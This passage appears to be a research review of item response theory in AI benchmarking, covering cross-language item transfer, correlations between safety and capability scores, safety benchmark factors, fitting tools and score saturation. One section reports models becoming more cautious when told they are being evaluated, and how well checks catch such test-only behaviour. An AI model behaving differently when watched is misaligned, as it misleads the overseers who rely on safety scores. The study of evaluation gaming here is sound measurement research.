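Translation is a cleaner test than a change of domain, because the questions stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages. The paper's version of Global MMLU has 400 exam questions from six subject areas, in 7 languages. The study ran just over 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on each benchmark and collected 568,900 answers in total.

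Dhar and colleagues fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter models separately in each language, then checked whether the items kept the same order across languages. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of languages.

| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Chance of guessing correctly | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Slope | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Slopes hardly carried over between languages. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Telugu. Noisy estimates don't seem to be the main reason, because parameters estimated from two halves of the model pool were similar within the same language.

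Dhar and colleagues conclude that difficulty transfers reliably between languages, which overstates an average correlation of 0.5. The correlation also varied widely between language pairs. On MGSM, it was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Swahili was an outlier on both MGSM and Global MMLU. On Global MMLU, difficulties agreed better for science and medicine (0.59) than for the other subjects (0.49), perhaps because humanities and business questions depend more on culture.

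Dhar and colleagues also tested whether a language makes every item harder or only certain items. An item shows differential item functioning, a failure of measurement invariance in a single item, if it becomes harder or easier for one group after allowing for the group's overall level. The test needs anchors, which are items the analyst assumes haven't changed. Dhar and colleagues chose the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages and used them to put each language on the English scale.

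Of the non-anchor items, 48% on MGSM and 32% on Global MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. If the anchors are counted as unchanged, the shares are about 36% and 24% of all items. The average shift was 1.14 difficulty units on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. Some of this is probably estimation error, because Global MMLU has the larger average shift but a smaller share of items with significant shifts. Pooled over both benchmarks, the shifts change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points on an item it would otherwise get right half the time.

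Model rankings carried over between languages much better than item rankings. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the items using one language's parameters, ranked the models on that half, and compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark in another language. For models left out of the IRT fit, the median rank correlation on MGSM was between 0.95 and 0.96, whichever formula they used. On Global MMLU, it fell from 0.88 with the one-parameter model to 0.78 with two parameters and 0.73 with three, because each additional parameter made the selection depend more on properties that don't carry over.

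The good results owe little to IRT, since selecting items by average accuracy did equally well, at 0.95 and 0.88. The models also vary in strength, which makes any two rankings of them agree more closely. Still, someone who applies English abilities and difficulties to another language should predict fairly well which models will score highest, but considerably less well which questions each model will get right. Per-model AUC depends on the order of the items, so it would show the larger loss.

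Both benchmarks are translated from English. A test written in Swahili by Swahili speakers might require knowledge that no translated exam covers, and the model rankings might then transfer less well.

### Safety scores that track capability

Safety tests are meant to measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In 2024, some researchers worried that the two were too closely related. If safety scores rise automatically as models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and measured how far safety benchmarks allowed it. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on the first principal component of results on 12 capability benchmarks, which captured about 71% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and various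 safety scores, which were oriented so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the matter | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when the text leaves the matter open | −0.37 |
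| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A capability estimate therefore predicted the first three safety scores as well as it predicted a typical capability score. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability while tests of behavioural tendencies may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without checking a test's correlation with capability.

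*Safetywashing* counts negative correlations as low because developers can't use them to present capability gains as safety progress. For forecasting, however, a correlation of −0.67 is as useful as one of 0.67. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a forecaster who knew this could have predicted sycophancy from capability. The correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about −0.66 to 0.02 across 26 models.

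### BenchMIRT's two dimensions

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, examines the same question using individual items. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional IRT model to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks, six that test reasoning and ten from a safety suite. The fitting procedure did not use these categories, but each time Ai2 ran the analysis, it found two main dimensions that matched them.

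Two of the safety benchmarks were closer to reasoning. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension. One BBQ item, about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, is meant to detect age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who is who. Ren and colleagues' split of BBQ into ambiguous and disambiguated questions explains part of the correlation, since the disambiguated questions also test reading. It doesn't explain all of it, because the ambiguous questions showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction in 2024.

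The other exception was WMDP, which covers dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. In this suite, a model scores well on WMDP by refusing or failing to supply the knowledge, so models that reason better get lower scores. Reasoning ability predicts WMDP scores at least as well as it predicts BBQ scores, but a forecaster who expected better models to get better safety scores would get the direction wrong.

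Some benchmarks combine items of both kinds. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests, which relate to the safety dimension, and harmless ones that look suspicious, which relate to reasoning. On HarmBench, a test of compliance with harmful requests, both the plain requests and those with added context were related to safety, but requests for copyrighted text were much less closely related to it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, likewise found that one dimension is too few but could not establish what the additional dimensions represent. The audit also considers whether items work the same way for different developers' models, but it had only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, too few to show that separate item estimates for each developer would be reliable.

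BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for its baseline. However, Ai2 found that a plain benchmark average was slightly better at ranking models by their results on randomly held-out items. The two dimensions are therefore more useful for identifying what an item measures than for choosing between models. The figures also don't show how well reasoning results alone would predict a safety score.

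Whether safety scores follow capability depends a good deal on which tests are counted as safety tests, so finding a separate safety dimension does not necessarily contradict Ren and colleagues. Their safety benchmarks included tests of moral knowledge and misconceptions, and even GPQA, which some researchers use to study how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do. Ai2's suite has more tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests.

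### Three kinds of safe behaviour

Even among safety benchmarks, a model's score on one may not predict its score on another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the ability estimates for the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

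The first factor is called refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will improve on the first two benchmarks and get worse on the third. If it gains 10 points on each of the first two and loses 10 on the third, its average across the three rises by 3.3 points, even though it has only become more cautious.

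The second factor, truthfulness, had a correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness, so how strictly a model refuses harmful requests is essentially no help in predicting how truthful it is. The truthfulness factor may partly measure capability, because TruthfulQA helps define it and TruthfulQA scores correlated strongly with general capability in Ren and colleagues' data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no capability benchmarks that would settle this.

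The third factor, contextual harm, correlated at 0.65 with refusal strictness. It is the least convincing of the three because it rests on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Those are also the only two of the eight that score answers by searching for set phrases. AdvBench consists of harmful requests much like HarmBench's, so the scoring method could explain why it is separate from the refusal tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

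*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that predicting one safety benchmark from another is an ill-posed test of an ability estimate, because the benchmarks cover different harms rather than one underlying competence. This is right for predictions between refusal and truthfulness benchmarks, but too strong as a general rule. An estimate from HarmBench predicts results on SORRY-Bench well, and even on OR-Bench-Hard if the forecaster reverses the sign.

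A safety estimate can also fail to carry over when the benchmark stays the same and only the instructions change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every HarmBench item, the median ability rose by 1.69 units. With that increase, a model that would normally refuse an item half the time would refuse it 84% of the time. A model that behaved this way only during tests would look much safer than it is in use.

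The answers alone often didn't reveal the change. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, caught only 35% of these runs, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of normal models. A uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability, just as a uniformly harder translation looks like a weaker model. Comparing the new estimate with the model's earlier one caught 84%. When models were cautious only on certain items, their ability estimates moved by about 0.3 units, but the pattern check caught at least 90% of the runs. These models were following a prompt, and a model trained to hide the difference could be harder to catch.

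### Which changes cost the most

Several of these studies report correlations across models, which allows a rough ranking. The table adds Epoch AI's earlier comparison of benchmarks from the same and different subject categories.

| What changes | Correlation without the change | Correlation with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Language, for arithmetic problems | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Language, for exam questions | 1.00 | 0.88 |
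| Subject category, for capability benchmarks | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Behaviour, from refusal to truthfulness | 0.89 | 0.01 |

A change of language weakens the estimates least for arithmetic. For exam questions, the loss is about the same as for a change of subject, though the baseline of 1.00 is too high because it compares half of a benchmark with the whole benchmark, including that half. Estimates can lose all their predictive value when the safety behaviour changes, as in the last row, though the correlation of 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm shows a milder loss. Other results can't be compared on this scale. Ge and colleagues found little loss for new pairings of language models and scaffolds but measured it with AUC, and Zhang and colleagues fitted new abilities for each new subject instead of carrying estimates over.

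The order would be different when predicting scores instead of rankings. In the example based on METR's figures, moving from programming to computer use produced an error of 68 percentage points, far more than the typical shift in a translated item. But if the gap between the two domains is stable, forecasters can correct most of that error using earlier models' results. This correction doesn't work between refusal and truthfulness, because the earlier results show no usable relation between them.

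## Whether estimates hold for new and stronger models

Most forecasts are about new models, which are often stronger than any of the models used to estimate the item difficulties and slopes. The four views also disagree about whether those estimates still apply. If one ability determines performance, they do, because a stronger model is only further along the same item curves. If models have several abilities, the curves could give wrong predictions for a model with an unfamiliar mix of strengths. On the shared-progress view, the curves should keep working as long as developers improve the same skills together. Supporters of skill lists try to measure difficulty without using other models' answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes that IRT's item parameters depend on the population that took the test.

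### Few test-takers and many items

Educational tests usually have far more test-takers than questions, whereas AI data usually have far more questions than models. Krumdick and colleagues' dataset has 65 models and 109,564 questions, so a two-parameter fit estimates each question's difficulty and slope from 65 answers.

If the abilities are known and every slope is 1, the standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly

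1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of models and p is their chance of answering correctly, taken here to be the same for all of them. With 65 models and a 50% chance, the error is 0.25. With a 5% chance it is 0.57, enough to turn a true 50% into a forecast of 36% or 64%. The hardest items matter most for stronger models, and their difficulties are among the least certain.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the 65 models were independent. Models in the same family share training data and are often built from the same earlier model, so they tend to get the same items unexpectedly right or wrong. If the 65 models were 13 families of five, and these unexpected results on an item had a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the models would provide about as much information as 65 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 22, independent ones. The standard error would then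 rise from 0.25 to 0.43.

The abilities may also be unevenly spread. Some fitting methods assume a bell curve, but a leaderboard might have many small open models, a few very strong ones and almost none in between. If an item's difficulty falls in that gap, almost all its answers come from models far below or far above it. The formula then determines almost entirely the shape of the item's curve in the gap, where the next mid-sized model might fall.

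*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies simple checks to the table of answers before fitting a one-parameter model. One averages 4p(1 − p) over the items, where p is now the share of models that solved each item. An item that half the models solve contributes 1, and an item that 5% solve contributes 0.19. The average should be at least 0.3. Another check measures how often the answers contradict the order of models and items that a one-parameter fit implies, with a limit of 30%.

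### Testing the fitting tools

Nobody knows the true abilities and difficulties behind real answers, so an analyst can't check directly whether a fit recovered them. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulated answers instead. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated answers under three common IRT models, and checked how well four estimation tools recovered the true values across 18,000 simulation conditions.

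Two of the tools are long established. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over each test-taker's possible abilities, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a large sample of parameter values plausible given the answers. The other two are newer to this field and work better on large tables. Variational inference replaces the full range of plausible values with a simpler distribution that is quick to fit. The fourth tool, from *Lost in Benchmarks?* by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, is a neural network that estimates abilities and item parameters together.

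Jiang and colleagues found that classical tools can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable tools still ran, but their rankings and item estimates could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. AI data often meet both conditions. Collecting more models may not be enough if the new ones belong to the same few clusters.

In an appendix, Dhar and colleagues used results from about 100 AI models to fit 53 slices of their translated benchmarks in two ways, by variational inference and by searching for the single most probable set of values. The two methods agreed closely on the difficulties in the one-parameter model, but the slopes in the two- and three-parameter models collapsed under variational inference. A hundred AI models may therefore be enough to rank items by difficulty but not to estimate slopes with every method.

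Errors in an item's estimated slope affect forecasts most for models whose ability is far from the item's difficulty. If an analyst estimates a slope of 0.5 when the true slope is 1, the forecast for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty is still 50%. For a model three units above that, the forecast is 82% instead of the true 95%. A fit can therefore look accurate on the models used to make it and still give wrong forecasts for the next generation.

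Published fits often don't show this problem. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) notes that the neural estimator and the methods compared with it report only single best values, and it adds error ranges to the neural estimator without retraining it. The ranges were well calibrated only when the difficulties were treated as uncertain and the slopes as fixed, so the calibrated ranges leave out uncertainty about the slopes.

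### Predicting models better than the earlier ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of predicting a model's full benchmark score from its answers to 50 items. They used real answers from at least 84 models on each of 19 benchmarks. Every method could draw on complete results from a set of earlier models. In the easy version, the earlier models were a random 75% and the new models were the rest. In the hard version, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new models were the top 30%.

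The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | New models similar, 50 items | New models stronger, 50 items | New models stronger, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of randomly chosen items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on randomly chosen items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| IRT combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
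| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression has more than a third less error than the plain average when new models are similar to the earlier ones, but about three times as much when they are stronger. This is partly because regression pulls uncertain predictions toward the scores it has already seen. Suppose the earlier models averaged 40%, and the regression moves each new model's sample score 30% of the way toward 40%. A model with a true score of 45% would get a forecast of about 43.5%, a small bias worth accepting because the forecast is less noisy. A model with a true score of 80% would get about 68%, which is 12 points too low.

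The IRT methods hold up much better than regression, which is some evidence for the logistic curve. They still do slightly worse than the plain average, which uses no information about earlier models, and they fall further behind as the sample grows. Going from 50 to 200 items cuts the plain average's error by more than half, but cuts plain IRT's error only from 5.1 to 3.0. More answers reduce sampling noise but don't correct item parameters that are wrong for strong models.

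Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models, but its advantage was small and almost disappeared with samples of 200 items. AIPW starts from the plain average and corrects for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a model gets 60% of the sampled items right, and a predictor based on other models' answers expects 65% on those items but 60% on the rest. The sample was probably easy. With a small sample from a 1,000-item benchmark, AIPW would lower the estimate by almost 5 points, to about 55%. A predictor that is 10 points too low on both sets of items would give the same correction, because AIPW uses only the difference between the two expected scores.

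For nearly every method except the plain average, errors were also larger when a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers was less similar to those of earlier models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that no method beats a plain average given twice as many items, even for similar models. Their average errors don't quite support this, since the regression's error is 2.9 with 50 items and the plain average's is 3.3 with 100.

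The hard version is more difficult than most real forecasts. It leaves out the middle fifth of models, so every new model is much stronger than every earlier one. A forecaster today can fit the items on the current best models and needs to predict one that is only somewhat better. The test is too easy in another way, because all 11 methods have some of the new model's answers on the target benchmark. A forecaster who applies an ability estimate to a benchmark the model hasn't taken has no such answers, and so can't use a plain average or AIPW. Krumdick and colleagues did predict unseen tasks, but they chose their test models at random, so their errors of 6 or 7 points are for models similar to the ones used for fitting.

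The main response so far has been to build a better regression. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose items that predict the total score without duplicating one another, then fit a regression that can also use pairs of items. With 30 earlier models to learn from, this method beat the existing ones on both error and ranking, but it did poorly with very few. They also found that Metabench, an IRT-based method, needs many models for a good fit and tends to do badly with a few dozen. Its developers used records from more than 5,000 models, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026).

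Including some strong models in the fit seems to help. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) shortens benchmarks using the answers of five earlier models. Choosing five from across the range of scores worked better than choosing only low scorers, but the other ways of choosing them made no significant difference.

### Near-perfect scores

Stronger models also push scores toward 100%, where a score says little about ability. Solving the ECI's formula for capability gives

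C = D + (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the score as a fraction. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the implied capabilities are:

| Score | Capability above the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 29 |
| 99% | 46 |
| 99.9% | 69 |
| 100% | infinite |

Raising a benchmark score from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points to the capability estimate, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 7. On a 200-item test, a single wrong answer key could turn 99.5% into 99%, also lowering the estimate by 7 points. That is more than the five ECI points between Claude Fable 5.2 and the previous record holder. But the fit combines many scores, so one saturated benchmark wouldn't move the index by that much.

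*A benchmark is a sensor* calculates the same effect for a private set of very hard FrontierMath problems. A score of 50% would imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is the benchmark's noise divided by the steepness of its curve, and the curve is about one-fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%. These figures assume equal noise at both scores. Under Epoch AI's rule, noise shrinks near 100%, so the uncertainty at 95% would be only a little more than twice that at 50%.

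That shrinking noise may explain why, as Tim H found in November 2026, the index is sensitive to Epoch AI's practice of recording perfect scores as 99.9%. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Take two benchmarks with slopes of 0.1, noise levels of 0.10, and difficulties of 130 and 150. A model scores 100% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one. The harder benchmark alone would put its capability at 150, and the best fit to both scores is:

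| Value recorded for the perfect score | Least squares | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 151.4 | 155.1 |
| 99.9% | 151.5 | 158.5 |
| 99.99% | 151.6 | 161.4 |

The analyst's choice of how far below 100% to record the score hardly matters with least squares, Epoch AI's earlier method, because a prediction a few points below a perfect score adds very little to the squared error. Under the beta distribution, the same miss is much less likely, because the distribution allows almost no noise near 100%. Its likelihood depends on the logarithm of the distance the analyst chose. In this example, the choice changes the model's predicted score on a third benchmark, with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope, from 50% to 65%.

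Epoch AI's rule that a model needs four scores between 10% and 90% limits this effect. If the model in the example had scored 50% on four benchmarks like the harder one, the three estimates would range from 151.9 to 154.7. The effect should be largest for models with several perfect scores on old benchmarks and few results on hard ones.

### Benchmarks that nearly every model fails

Scores near zero affect the estimates for benchmarks more than those for models. Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimates the difficulty of benchmarks on which almost every model scores near zero. Such scores could come from either a very hard benchmark with an ordinary slope or a moderately hard one with a steep slope.

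For example, a model of capability 150 has an expected score of 2.3% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.25. With a more typical slope of 0.1, a difficulty of 187.5 gives the same score, so a fit with those values also matches the data. For a new model of capability 165, the true expected score is 50%, but that fit predicts under 10%. Progress on the benchmark will then look like a sudden jump, although the new model is only 15 points more capable.

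If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the scores put no upper limit on its difficulty, because an impossible benchmark would produce the same zeros as one just out of reach. The estimate then depends on the value recorded for a zero and on the prior. A prior that expects most items to be of average difficulty lowers the difficulty estimate and could make an impossible item look merely hard. The forecaster learns the difficulty only when some model starts to succeed.

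### Contamination and the spacing of the scale

Contamination, the leaking of test items into training data, can distort the scale even where scores are far from 0% and 100%. Suppose leaked items raise a model's score from 80% to 90% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. An estimate based on that benchmark alone would rise by about 8 points. On a clean benchmark with the same slope, where the model's true chance is 50%, the forecast would then be 69%. If the leak helped all recent models about equally, their order would stay the same, but they would all appear further ahead of older models than they are.

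*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fits a capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models and uses it to estimate how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of capability. Ten benchmarks with results from both before and after July 2024 link the older and newer models. Developers reported 40% of the scores on these ten, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

Zhu's planned test for contamination compared models released before and after each benchmark came out. It couldn't work for seven of the ten benchmarks, because they are older than nearly every model in the data. A second test looked for benchmarks that were unexpectedly easy or hard for models from particular years, given those models' capability. It flagged six of the nine benchmarks it could be used on. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between models from different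 years.

Zhu then refitted the scale without the six. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the price results changed much more. The table shows the yearly fall in the log of the price per token, adjusted for capability, under three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

| Handling of errors | All ten benchmarks | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
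|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Shrink uncertain estimates toward the average for new models that month | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Average over many plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

In the top row, the annual price decline goes from 59% to 32%. The bottom row uses the method Zhu committed to in advance. Its interval includes zero, so the planned analysis doesn't establish any change. Zhu argues that this method understates the link between price and capability, which would hide part of the effect. That explanation is reasonable, but Zhu added the shrinkage method only after the first public version of the paper.

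For example, suppose two models are on sale in the same month, and the better one is ahead by one unit of capability and has a log price higher by 1. Each unit of capability then adds 1 to the log price. If a third model arrives at the better one's price with one more unit of capability, the adjusted log price has fallen by 1. If the gap between the first two models were 2 units instead, and the third model's lead were still 1, the models would be in the same order, but each unit would add only 0.5 and the adjusted log price would fall by only 0.5. In Zhu's data, removing the six benchmarks similarly halved the estimated value of a unit of capability in the top two rows, while the measured gain in capability barely changed.

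Clipping had little effect on this index. Recording perfect scores half as far below 100% changed the rate under the planned method from 0.50 to 0.49, measured on a slightly larger set of models.

### Which uses need only the order

Choosing the stronger of two models or building a leaderboard requires only the order of the models. Predicting which items a model will get right depends mainly on the order of the items. Zhu's figure of 0.998 is reassuring for choosing between models.

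If an analyst stretches part of the ability scale and redraws every item's curve to match, each model's predicted scores stay the same. Within the range of earlier models, fitting the curves to the data therefore corrects for most mistakes in spacing. Beyond that range there are no answers to fit, so score forecasts depend on how the analyst extends the curves. Ho and colleagues' straight line fitted their scores about as well as the logistic curve did, but a gain from 98% to 99% represents the same progress as a gain from 50% to 51% on the line, and about 18 times as much on the curve.

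Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* reports that the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. This means that one group improved more than twice as fast only if a point represents the same difference in ability all along the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that modelling assumptions determine this spacing, and suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain why both the ECI and METR's time horizons seemed to speed up in 2024. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, their estimate of progress moved only moderately, which is some evidence against a large artefact. But random removal is a weak test for a fault that most of the older benchmarks share, and Zhu's targeted removal is closer to the test needed.

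Even the ranking of models is less reliable for narrow skills. For each of five benchmarks with published answers to individual questions, Zhu estimated models' abilities from that benchmark's questions alone and compared them with the general scale. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was 0.10.
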